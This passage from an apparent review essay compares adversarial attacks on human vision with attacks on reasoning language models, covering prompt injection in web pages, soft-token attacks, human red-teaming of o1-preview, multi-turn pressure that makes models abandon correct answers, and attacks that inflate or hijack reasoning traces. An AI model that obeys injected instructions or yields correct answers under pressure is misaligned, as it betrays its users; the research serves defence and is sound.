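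Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes some mistakes on noisy or naturally varying inputs and its inputs have enough dimensions. This gives some reason to expect that better attacks on people exist, but it doesn't imply that people and networks share the same adversarial examples.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) provides the best evidence that the choice of model matters. The researchers recruited 119 people online and showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds without a mask. The participants then chose among nine kinds of animal, with no time limit. The researchers designed the perturbations using several versions of ResNet-50, a feedforward classifier, one with ordinary training and the rest with adversarial training.

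They measured perturbation size as Guo and colleagues did in their attack on a monkey's cortex, and allowed sizes up to 30. A perturbation of size 30, spread evenly over the picture, changes each value by about 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Random changes of this size raised people's error rate only from 11.6 per cent on clean pictures to 13.4 per cent. Perturbations from the ordinary network also had very little effect. With perturbations from an adversarially trained network, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attacker chose a particular animal in advance, people reported it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent expected from guessing.

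People saw perturbations made with an ordinary network and with an adversarially trained one, at the same sizes and for the same time. Their resistance to the ordinary network's perturbations cannot be a general resistance to changes of that size, because it depended on which network the attacker used. People were still harder to fool than machines. Fooling them typically took a perturbation about twice as large as fooling a separately trained network of the same kind.

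This supports the general explanation that attacks fail to transfer, but not the specific idea that they fail because the attacker's network lacks feedback. Both kinds of ResNet-50 are feedforward, and the difference in results came from adversarial training alone. A plausible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore very small changes, which forces an attacker to alter larger structures, such as outlines, that people also use. Veerabadran and colleagues list recurrence as only one of four likely reasons for the gap between people and networks, along with people's richer visual experience, the wider range of tasks human vision serves, and networks' poor representation of objects in three dimensions.

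Attacks can also fail to transfer between artificial systems. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, fitted networks to brain scans of people looking at photographs, so that each network predicted activity in areas that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes. The networks predicted the scans about equally well, but a small perturbation designed to change one standard network's prediction often failed to change another's. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks transferred better. Some attacks do transfer between standard classifiers, since Szegedy and colleagues had found that these share many of the patterns that change their labels. But failures are common enough that feedback isn't needed to explain why an attack fails to transfer to a person.

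Guo and colleagues' monkey experiment shows how much a brain's apparent robustness can depend on the attacker's model. On average, a perturbation of size 4 was enough to make a site in IT respond to its least favoured category as strongly as it normally did to its most favoured one. The altered pictures usually did not look like the favoured category. As the researchers' model of the cortex improved, the effect of a perturbation of size 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. If testing had stopped after the second day, the same cells would have seemed much more robust.

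Even adversarially trained networks are poor substitutes for people in some respects. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, synthesised 1,008 images, each designed to make two such networks confidently disagree, for example with one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers without a time limit. The targeted networks agreed with individual people 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The majority answer of other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85 per cent of the time. Because the images were wholly synthetic, the result does not show how far small perturbations can mislead people, but it does suggest that attacks built on these networks will miss some human weaknesses. Gaziv and colleagues treat their own results as a lower limit.

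The same four networks agreed with people 64.6 to 72 per cent of the time on images that targeted other networks, considerably more often than each did on images designed against it. People have had a similar advantage in these experiments, because the attackers designed the images to fool networks. Reznik and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's earlier suggestion that individual brains may have their own vulnerabilities, which remain hidden because it is hard to target one person's visual system directly. They add that their own data cannot show whether this is so.

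### Longer displays of attacked pictures

In the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv and colleagues also tested viewing times from 17 to 800 milliseconds, with perturbations of size 20. People misidentified the animals about as often at viewing times up to 800 milliseconds as they did at the original 200. At shorter times, the error rate was the same or modestly higher.

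This is the most direct evidence here that extra viewing time fails to protect people, and it concerns how people name the object. But the experiment varied how long people looked more than how long their brains could process the picture. No mask followed the picture, so there may have been time for feedback even when people saw it for only 17 milliseconds. If feedback had its full effect in every condition, the results would look much the same, even if feedback had helped.

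It is also unclear whether the original answers were still correct after the pictures were altered. Guo and colleagues point out that pasting in part of another object already works at sizes above 20. Gaziv and colleagues' alterations did more than crude mixing, since blending in a photograph of the target animal, at sizes up to 30, did not make people report that animal more often than they did for unaltered pictures. But if most people look at an altered dog for 800 milliseconds and see a bird, it is hard to insist that the picture still plainly shows a dog, and extra time can't correct an answer that has become reasonable.

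*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) shows one way to vary viewing time. Twelve observers saw each object for 40 milliseconds and another 12 saw it for 150 milliseconds. All of them later saw the same pictures without a time limit and took 2 seconds on average. The observers found the untimed task very easy, but the objects were in odd positions and the pictures had no adversarial perturbations. They had also already seen every picture in the timed task, which could matter more in a study of subtle perturbations.

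In *The Influence of Expectations on Recurrent Processing During Challenging Image Recognition*, Ortiz, Schmitt and de Lange (2025) used Gaziv and colleagues' method to attack animal pictures and showed each one for 500 milliseconds. They adjusted the perturbations to lower people's accuracy to about 75 per cent. Their preliminary report covers seven people and includes no statistical tests. They plan to record the magnetic fields of volunteers' brains, which could show whether attacked pictures take the cortex longer to identify, as partly hidden objects do. But the viewing time is fixed, so the experiment won't show whether a longer look helps.

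In monkeys, small perturbations still affect IT during a rough imitation of looking around a scene. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) showed monkeys eight parts of a scene in succession, each for about 180 milliseconds. They had altered each part, in ways nearly invisible to people, to push a small group of IT sites towards a chosen pattern of activity. The alterations shifted activity towards that pattern by an average of 2.9 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses, compared with 3.2 when the monkeys saw unrelated pictures for 100 milliseconds each.

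This shows that the signal reaches a high level of the visual system, but the researchers did not test what the monkeys saw. They suggest that many states of IT may correspond to a similar percept, in which case a large change in the cells' activity might not change what the animal sees. They also chose the parts of the scene in advance, whereas an attacker would not usually know where a person would look. The sequence lasted 1.6 seconds, but no single view lasted longer than 180 milliseconds, so the experiment cannot show the effect of studying one view for longer.

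### An experiment to separate the explanations

Suppose a pattern designed to fool a standard feedforward network has less effect on people the longer they look. Feedback in the brain may be correcting the error. Or the pattern may mislead only the first sweep of processing, because the attacker optimised it against a network with no recurrent processing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to design patterns against recurrent processing and show them for several different lengths of time.

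Researchers could train two networks on the same pictures, one feedforward and one with lateral and feedback connections that processes each picture for ten steps. Both should receive the same adversarial training, since Gaziv and colleagues' results show that training alone can determine whether an attack works on people. The researchers would then make three patterns of equal size for each photograph, one targeting the feedforward network, one targeting the recurrent network's answer after its first step, and one targeting its answer after all ten. To make the third pattern, they would trace each pixel's effect through every step and look for changes that the feedback fails to correct.

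Volunteers would name the object after seeing it for 50, 100, 200 or 800 milliseconds, followed by a mask, or with no time limit. Because a mask also removes information, they would need to see clean pictures and pictures with flipped patterns at every viewing time. These controls would show how much accuracy changes because of the lost information alone. Each volunteer should see each photograph only once, and the perturbations should be far too small for an attacker to simply paste in another object.

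The most informative condition uses the pattern designed against the recurrent network's final answer. If longer viewing weakens this pattern as much as the others, extra processing probably protects people even when the attacker has planned for it. If this pattern keeps its effect with longer viewing but the feedforward pattern does not, people resisted the feedforward pattern because it failed to transfer.

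If the pattern failed at every viewing time, the result would be harder to interpret, because the recurrent network might be a poor model of the brain. Researchers could reduce this doubt by checking that the network's accuracy on ordinary difficult pictures rises over its ten steps much as people's accuracy rises with viewing time. They could also check that the pattern fools a second, separately trained recurrent network. Even so, a failed attack would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better model of the brain might still produce a pattern that works.

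## The case that longer reasoning makes language models harder to attack

Researchers can set how much a language model reasons and, with access to its parameters, design attacks against the whole process, including the reasoning. With human viewers, processing time is hard to control, and nobody can yet compute an attack on everything the brain does with a picture.

In the first experiments of this kind, attacks that worked on a model that reasoned briefly mostly stopped working when it reasoned for longer, as long as the rule was clear. The results were much less encouraging when the rules were vague. Most comparisons on newer models change the training as well as the reasoning time, so they don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

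### Applying a rule to an unfamiliar attack

A language model usually learns its safety rules from examples of requests that it should and shouldn't answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why this training fails. The model has to infer the standard behind the examples, and it has to answer immediately, even in borderline cases. An attacker can therefore present a forbidden request in a form unlike any of the examples.

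Suppose a model has learned not to obey instructions found in web pages, and an attacker plants one in a page, disguised as an error message from the model's own software. If the model answers immediately, its response may depend on whether the message resembles the attacks it was trained on, but if it reasons first, it can work out that the message came from the page and that the rule applies. The same reasoning works against many other disguises.

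Zaremba and colleagues tested this idea in January 2025 on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's earliest reasoning models. They changed only the amount of reasoning they requested, without training the models against the attacks or telling them what to expect. Requesting more reasoning also improves the models' answers to ordinary questions.

They contrast longer reasoning with using more computation during training, which had done little to make models robust. On some jailbreak tests they cite, models trained with more computation were easier to attack. Developers can also increase the amount of reasoning for a single high-stakes task, whereas the computation used in training is fixed by the time anyone uses the model.

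### Sums with a planted wrong answer

The simplest experiments used arithmetic. Each prompt contained a maths problem, a marked block of text, and an instruction at the top to ignore everything inside the block. The attacker could write anything in the block but could not change the rest of the prompt. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

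One attack filled the block with many examples of problems with wrong answers, exploiting a language model's tendency to continue a pattern. The researchers measured the attack's strength by the length of the text. It wasn't adaptive, because every model received the same kind of examples. In another attack, a second language model wrote a prompt, received a description of the target's response, and tried again up to 25 times.

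Longer lists of examples made the attack more successful. But for a list of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the target reasoned longer. More reasoning also made the adaptive attacks less successful.

One of the published traces shows how a model can resist. The question was 66 × 53, and the block contained 22 examples that all pointed to 42. The model first separated the block from the question after it. It then considered answering 42 because, according to the text in the block, the user wanted that answer. It went back to the instruction at the top, noted that all the examples were inside the block, and concluded that it should treat the last question on its own. It then did the multiplication in parts and answered 3,498.

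The planted answer clearly influenced this reasoning, since it appeared there as a possible response. The model rejected it only after comparing it with the rule, and might have answered 42 if it had stopped earlier. Proponents expect reasoning to help in this way, although a single trace can't prove that the written steps caused the final answer.

More reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. When the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the correct answer, the attack rarely worked if the model reasoned very little, worked more often as reasoning increased, and then less often with further increases. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because the model needs some reasoning to solve the problem before multiplying the answer by seven, and more to recognise that it shouldn't follow the attacker's instruction.

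### Attacks computed from the model's parameters

Sceptics argue that people resist adversarial pictures because attackers designed the pictures for a different system. Zaremba and colleagues could address this objection for language models because they had access to their targets' parameters and could design attacks that took the models' reasoning into account.

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In a soft-token attack, the attacker puts invented embeddings, which needn't correspond to any real word, into the block in place of words. The attacker adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each number slightly in whichever direction makes the wrong answer more likely. This is the closest equivalent to the attack on the panda picture. Ordinary users can't do it because they can only submit text.

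The researchers collected traces of various lengths from the model. They then searched for embeddings that would make the model likely to write such a trace and follow it with the attacker's answer. They tested these embeddings on problems they hadn't used in the search.

Longer reasoning helped the model in nearly all of the tasks, which is good evidence that its benefit doesn't depend entirely on badly aimed attacks. But it didn't stop the strongest attacks. With no limit on the embeddings, their values grew to more than a thousand times their normal size, and a few soft tokens were enough to bring the attacks' success rate close to 100 per cent. The researchers therefore also tried limiting the embeddings to the average size of real ones. More reasoning helped here too, but with enough soft tokens the attacks still worked well at the longest reasoning tested. The limit also made it harder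 to search for attacks, so better ones of this kind may exist.

In one successful attack without the limit, the model had to find the smallest positive whole number b for which x² + bx + 2008 splits into two factors with whole-number terms. In its trace, the model reached the correct answer, 259, and noted that it should ignore the block, but it then gave 42 as its final answer.

The reasoning in this trace was sound, but it didn't protect the model. The search had rewarded this outcome, an ordinary trace followed by the wrong answer. Extra reasoning can protect a model only if its final answer depends on that reasoning, and this attack seems to have removed that dependence.

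With limited embeddings, the attack produced a less orderly trace. In one example, the model reread the prompt several times and described the block's contents differently each time, but it still reached the correct product.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

Zaremba and colleagues also tested prompt injection, which matters more in practice because models now browse the web for their users. They gave the model a factual question and a web page that contained the answer. The page also contained an attacker's instructions to output a particular word instead. In most settings, the attack success rate fell to zero as reasoning increased.

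In a more complicated version, the model received a series of web results, and the attacker controlled part of the last one. The attack's success rate again approached zero once reasoning passed a certain level. Repeating the injected instruction up to 256 times didn't help the attacker much. The researchers suggest this may be because other messages often came between the web page and the final answer.

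These attacks were fairly easy to recognise. The word the attacker wanted plainly didn't answer the question, so a model that compared its planned answer with the user's request would find a mismatch. The attacker also left the page's original contents alone. If someone had changed a fact on the page, there would have been no suspicious instruction to notice, and more reasoning about the same page might not have exposed the error.

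### Clear rules and rules with loopholes

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate the parts of its input, such as the user's instructions and the text of a web page.
2. A specification exists that says what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows that specification, either because it is in the prompt or because the model learned it in training.
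4. The model can apply the specification to a particular case, including cases unlike those in its training.

They claim that longer reasoning helps only with applying the specification, and that even there it isn't a complete solution. They compare the specification to a law and the model to a judge. More time can improve the judge's verdict, but it doesn't fix a badly written law.

The arithmetic task met the other three conditions by design. Markers separated the block from the rest of the prompt, the prompt stated an unambiguous rule in full, and each problem had one correct answer. This explains why the results were so good and why they may not carry over to ordinary safety rules.

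The results for those rules were mixed. In one test, the researchers combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 known jailbreaks. For each request, they averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the model's responses, to simulate an attacker who already knew which jailbreaks worked best. This average improved almost steadily as the model reasoned longer.

They then let a language model rewrite the requests freely. It succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how long the target reasoned. It usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which often left a question the target's rules allowed it to answer.

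In one example from a related test, the model refused to help plagiarise academic work. When the researchers asked how people had done this in the past, it described common kinds of plagiarism in general terms. The automatic grader counted this as a successful attack, but Zaremba and colleagues found nothing illegal in the response. If the rules permit an answer, reasoning about them for longer gives a model no grounds to refuse. Zaremba and colleagues describe the same problem with requests for information that is prohibited in some circumstances and allowed in others.

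They therefore blame a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules. This explanation is convenient for them, because it treats apparent failures of reasoning as failures of measurement, but it fits their other results. More reasoning helped on a separate set of OpenAI's rules, chosen for being unambiguous, even though the attacker was just as free to write prompts. The explanation is of little help to a developer, though. If a permitted answer contains information that someone can misuse, the attacker has still succeeded, and the remedy is a better specification.

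### Forty people trying to break the rules

Human testers may find weaknesses that an automated attack misses. Zaremba and colleagues asked 40 red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to make o1-preview break its rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The researchers ran the model at five levels of reasoning in random order, and the testers didn't know which level they were facing.

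The testers had to find 20 successful prompts at each of the five levels. The researchers then tested each level with the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred attacks that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The averages are rough because each is based on only 20 successes. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the standard error of each average would be about a fifth of its value, or roughly 2.5 attempts at the lowest level and 5 at the highest. The differences among the middle levels could easily be due to chance, but the one between the lowest and highest levels is probably real.

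The transfer results are slightly biased because the lowest reasoning level was tested on prompts that had beaten the highest, and vice versa. Prompts that fooled a model after long reasoning may be stronger, which would exaggerate the benefit of longer reasoning. But the other 60 prompts were the same for both levels, so this probably explains only part of the gap.

This experiment is also relevant to the mismatch between the grader and the rules. Expert human judges decided whether a response broke OpenAI's policies, so a harmless answer to a harmless question shouldn't have counted. Longer reasoning did help with these realistic safety rules, but only modestly. At the highest reasoning level, the testers needed about twice as many attempts, but they still found their 20 successful prompts. Having to make twice as many attempts may not be much of an obstacle for an attacker who can automate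 them.

### Training a model to reason about its rules

In the misuse tests and the human red-teaming, the prompt didn't contain the safety rules, so the models had to rely on what they had learned through deliberative alignment. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed this method for the company's o-series models. It teaches a model the text of the rules and trains it to consult them in its reasoning. In older methods, developers use written rules to decide which answers to reward but never show the rules to the model.

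OpenAI describes the training in four steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it safety-related requests together with the relevant rules, so that its reasoning traces refer to those rules. Another model, which can also see the rules, scores the results and filters out poor ones.
3. They delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the requests, traces and answers that remain. The model learns to recall the rules and reason about them without seeing them.
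4. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to make its reasoning more effective. The scoring model, which has access to the rules, supplies part of the reward.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask how to take payments that the police couldn't trace. In its reasoning, the model decodes the message, identifies it as an attempted trick, recalls its policy on illicit behaviour and decides to refuse. A model that had learned only to refuse certain phrases could have missed the request, because the encoded message contained none of them.

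According to OpenAI, its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than the company's older GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google, and it refused fewer harmless requests. Refusing fewer harmless requests matters because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. But o1 also differed from those models in its basic abilities and training, so the comparison can't show how much the reasoning time contributed.

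*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* also supports the training method. Its experiments suggest that models trained directly on refusals rely on superficial shortcuts, which fail when an attack differs from those in training. Models that learned to reason from guidelines resisted such attacks significantly better. Here too, the models differed in their training as well as their reasoning.

These results support the proponents' explanation of why reasoning might help, but they also suggest that the benefit of more time depends on earlier training. Although Zaremba and colleagues did no adversarial training for the tasks in their experiments, their models had already learned the safety rules and learned to consult them. Extra reasoning might do much less for a model without that preparation.

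### Nine newer models under repeated pressure

Some attacks press a model to abandon a correct answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models on 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they followed up with eight challenges in random order. Some challenges only expressed doubt, while others were rude, suggested a wrong answer, or claimed that an expert or most people disagreed.

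Li and colleagues wanted a score that would penalise a model for giving in early. They used

s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + …

where each s is 1 if the answer at that point is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and γ is a number below one half. At that value, a wrong answer in one round costs more than wrong answers in all the later rounds put together.

Eight of the nine models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, which answers without a reasoning trace, though the differences were fairly small (0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations). The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the highest accuracy before the challenges began but gave up a correct answer at least once on 347 of 664 questions. GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, did so on only 30 of 621.

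Both are reasoning models, so something other than the presence of reasoning must explain most of the difference between them. Li and colleagues suggest that certain training objectives may make some models more likely to give in. The models also had different weaknesses. Claude 4.5 was especially sensitive to the claim that most people disagreed, while Grok-4.1, from xAI, failed most often when the challenger suggested a specific wrong answer.

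The comparison with GPT-4o is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning time, because GPT-4o is an older model with different training and gave fewer correct answers to begin with. Li and colleagues ran every model at its default settings and did not vary how long any of them reasoned. To test the effect of time, they would have needed to challenge the same model at several reasoning levels.

They also challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its mind would have received a perfect score. This is a concern because confidence, which they calculated from the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer, averaged 93.5 per cent and had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.07). Li and colleagues think that writing a long justification may make a model overconfident, though they didn't compare long traces with short ones.

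This weakness undermined a defence that had worked for models without reasoning traces, in which the conversation records the model's confidence in each earlier answer. In a test on GPT-5.1, average accuracy under pressure was 98.5 per cent without the defence, 98.3 per cent with confidence in the final answer, and 98.9 per cent with random numbers in place of confidence. The differences are tiny and give no sign that the real confidence scores helped.

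A fairer test would also challenge the model's wrong answers with good evidence. If longer reasoning improves judgement, the model should keep more of its correct answers and give up more of its wrong ones. If it only makes the model less likely to change its answers, the model will keep the wrong ones too.

### Extended thinking in recent Claude models

Some system cards, the reports developers publish on their pre-release tests, compare the same model with and without extended reasoning. These comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning time than comparisons between different models do. The published figures for Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 show no consistent benefit from extended reasoning.

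*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an Anthropic card from April 2026, covers attacks on models that operate a computer. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12.0 per cent of single attempts succeeded with extended thinking and 14.4 per cent with standard thinking. For the more resistant Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 0.43 and 0.39 per cent. These figures need some caution because the summary gives inconsistent ones for a different test. Even if accurate, they show a small benefit from extended thinking for Sonnet 4.6 and practically no difference for Mythos Preview.

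The result for a browser agent, a model that navigates web pages for a user, points slightly the other way. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports on the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. With thinking on, 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5 per cent succeeded with them. With thinking off and the safeguards apparently still in place, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. This is weak evidence that thinking made the model more vulnerable, because the difference is only half a percentage point and the safeguards had already stopped almost every attack.

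The differences between models were much larger. Without safeguards, the attack success rate in the browser test was 50.7 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 5.9 per cent for Mythos Preview. All three had extended thinking on, so its presence can't explain the improvement.

VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded in a graphical interface with extended thinking. The higher success rate doesn't show that extended thinking did any harm, because a graphical interface gives an attacker different opportunities from a coding environment.

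Later cards report further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external test of prompt injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. New models differ in training and abilities, so these gains don't show what reasoning time contributes.

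The Claude results don't contradict the experiments on o1, which used different models and attacks and compared several levels of reasoning. Newer models may also have learned to resist common injections without much reasoning, which would leave less room for extra reasoning to help. A stronger test would keep the model, task and safeguards the same, vary only the reasoning budget, and let attackers search for a new attack at each level. Attackers might also find attacks that work better on longer traces.

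## The case that longer reasoning gives attackers more to exploit

When a model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, an attacker can try to run up the computing bill, divert one of the many reasoning steps, or find useful information in the text. Researchers have tried all three. Some of these attacks can harm a developer but leave the final answer correct, so they don't contradict the evidence that longer reasoning makes answers harder to manipulate.

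### Making a model waste computation

Attackers exploited variable processing time before reasoning models existed. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use far more energy or time than usual. The following year, Hong and colleagues slowed down image classifiers that answer partway through their layers if they are already confident. Such a classifier might need only the first few layers to recognize a panda in a clear photograph. An attacker can alter the photograph so that the network doesn't become confident until much later, which removes the time saved. Kumar, Roh and colleagues report in *OverThink* (2025) that these early attacks also tended to degrade the networks' answers, which could reveal the attack.

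A reasoning model's workload varies too, because the model keeps writing until it ends its own trace. Kumar and colleagues tried to lengthen the trace without changing the answer. They placed a time-consuming side problem in material a model retrieves for its user, such as a web page, so that the model would work through the problem and then answer the user's question as usual. The user would notice nothing, and whoever runs the application would pay for the extra tokens.

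The attack worked to some degree on all nine models in the main test. On questions about short passages, the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 grew 46-fold, from about 160 tokens to 7,440. The model answered every question correctly with and without the attack. On another set of factual questions, its reasoning grew 13-fold, from 570 tokens to 7,150. The attack added roughly 7,000 tokens each time, so the 46-fold figure mostly reflects how little reasoning the easy passage questions needed. The open model DeepSeek-R1 was much less affected on puzzles that require several steps of reasoning about a story, where its reasoning at most doubled in length.

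Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, were also vulnerable. The most effective version of the attack made them use 2.8 to 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens, depending on the agent, and the finished programs still passed all their tests.

Kumar and colleagues also found that newer models were no more resistant than older ones. Claude 3.7 wrote 1,710 reasoning tokens under attack, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900. That comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how much Fable 5 normally writes. The evidence for OpenAI's models is better because o3-mini and the newer GPT-5 both normally wrote about 560 tokens on the same factual questions. The attack raised this to 2,180 for o3-mini and 3,610 for GPT-5.

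These models answered the user's question correctly, but they also followed an instruction the user never gave, which makes the attack a prompt injection. Checking the answer against the question may have protected models in the web-page experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, but it doesn't help when the answer is right and the harm is the amount of reasoning used to reach it.

An attacker can also be the user. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that cause very long traces. Across eight target models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the prompts produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens.

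Liu and colleagues then simulated a server that handles requests one at a time. When 10 per cent of requests were hostile and the server allowed responses of up to about 32,000 tokens, the hostile requests took up 64.3 per cent of the computing time. On average, a hostile request therefore took about 16 times as long as an honest one. The server handled half as many honest requests per minute as it did without the attack.

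The simulation probably overstates the effect on a service whose users ask difficult questions, because its honest requests were all short factual questions. In a separate test on one open model, competition mathematics problems produced responses of about 12,700 tokens, and a version of the attack produced 19,700, only about 55% more.

### Traces that are unusually short or long

Changing the length of a reasoning trace can affect the model's answer as well as its running cost. Zaremba and colleagues tested an attack they call "think less", which tries to make a model reason less than it otherwise would. If short reasoning leaves a model vulnerable, an attacker who can shorten the reasoning removes the protection that longer reasoning provides.

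They added this attempt to an attack that fills the prompt with 64 misleading examples. The addition made the attack more successful, especially on o1-mini, whose reasoning it shortened considerably. The larger o1-preview was much more resistant, although the researchers warn that other prompts might work on it.

So developers who set a high reasoning level can't be sure that the model will use it. Zaremba and colleagues checked whether their other attacks had worked by shortening the reasoning. Most barely changed its length, and some increased it, so shortened reasoning doesn't seem to explain why those attacks succeeded.

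Zaremba and colleagues also compared the longest 5 per cent of traces at each reasoning level with traces of median length. Attacks succeeded more often on the longest traces at every level except the lowest. The researchers call this "nerd sniping" and think the models had become stuck in unproductive loops.

This is compatible with their main finding, that attacks succeed less often as models reason more, because the main finding compares different reasoning levels, whereas this one compares different traces at the same level. In an invented example, 95 of every 100 attacked inputs are straightforward and 5 are confusing, and the confusing ones always produce the longest traces. At a low reasoning level, attacks succeed on 20 per cent of the straightforward inputs and 60 per cent of the confusing ones. At a high level, they succeed on 4 per cent and 40 per cent. Raising the level cuts the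 overall success rate from 22 per cent to about 6 per cent, but at either level, attacks still succeed most often on the longest traces.

In this example, a long trace is only a sign of a confusing input. But the extra length could itself do harm, for instance if the model spends its effort on a distraction and never considers the rules. Zaremba and colleagues saw some attacks of this kind when they let a language model search for new ones. Comparing long and median traces can't separate the two explanations, because the researchers didn't control how long each trace became. They could do so by taking attacked inputs that produce very long traces and stopping some of those traces early while letting others run. If the length itself does harm, stopping early should make the attack less successful.

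### Errors inside the trace

Attackers can also target the content of the trace. Even a trace with no errors can weaken a safeguard. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that long stretches of harmless reasoning can make reasoning models less likely to refuse forbidden requests.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, studied how models continue from faulty work. They gave 13 language models the first steps of solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to finish. Some of these partial solutions were correct, and others contained one of five kinds of change, with 100 problems for each kind.

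Wrong calculations lowered average accuracy the most, from 96 to 78 per cent. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more, and gives away half. The partial solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. On a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake, redid the calculation and got the right answer.

Larger models lost much less accuracy. The accuracy of Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral AI, fell from 80 to 22 per cent, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99 to 92 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's didn't fall at all. With only 100 problems, differences of a few points between the large models could easily be due to chance.

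The other changes had smaller effects. Switching units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered average accuracy by about 9 percentage points, though some questions didn't specify a unit for the answer. A false equation attributed to the problem's author lowered it by about 3 points, missing steps by about 2, and irrelevant additions by less than 1.

The false equation sometimes caused errors indirectly. One problem asked how many squats someone would do after adding five each day. After reading the false equation, Ministral 8B reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grew, and answered 60 instead of 45, even though it didn't adopt the equation. Checking each calculation wouldn't have caught this, because the calculations were correct for the problem as the model had reinterpreted it.

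The researchers in this study supplied short solutions that contained the errors. A model might rely on a solution in its prompt more or less than on its own reasoning, and it might do better with thousands of tokens to find the mistake. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) came closer to attacking the reasoning trace itself in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took traces that nine open reasoning models had written while solving problems correctly, changed each trace at one of five points, and let the same model continue from there.

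The changes included wrong steps, invented mathematical facts and unrelated encyclopedia text. The researchers continued each altered trace eight times and counted a recovery if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered from nearly all the changes, though early changes did more damage than late ones and the smallest model did worst. The two strongest models stayed above 99 per cent accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

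The models seemed to recover by questioning what they had just written. Normally, about 15 per cent of the sentences in a trace expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences. The most consistent damage came when another language model reworded the trace so far in a more confident style, without adding any errors. The reasoning models then continued in that style, expressed about half as much doubt as usual, and got more answers wrong. When the rewording came early, most of the models also wrote much shorter traces.

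Von Recum and colleagues changed models' reasoning on logic problems and found that adding the word "Wait" after the change helped the models recover. When the change was the opening of an unrelated train of thought, inserted a tenth of the way through the reasoning, "Wait" raised recovery by about 20 percentage points. After a wrong step at the same point, it raised recovery by only 1 point, probably because the models already caught most of those errors. This supports the view that reasoning helps by giving a model a chance to reconsider, but it also means that an attacker might do more harm by discouraging doubt than by adding a mistake.

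Nobody searched for errors that these models would fail to notice, so the study provides little evidence about a determined attacker. It resembles the experiments in which people recognise objects from randomly chosen fragments, where the fragments aren't selected to cause a particular mistake. Every model could also solve the study's problems unaided, and the answers were ones a model could check. A model deciding whether a request breaks a vague rule can't check its conclusion by repeating a calculation.

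Recovery also made the reasoning longer. A wrong step added 9 to 32 per cent to the total length in eight of the nine models. Irrelevant encyclopedia text added at least 50 per cent and, in the smallest model, more than six times the original length. An attack that fails to change the answer can still waste computation, and a model with a tight limit on its reasoning may run out of tokens before it recovers.

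### What a visible trace gives away

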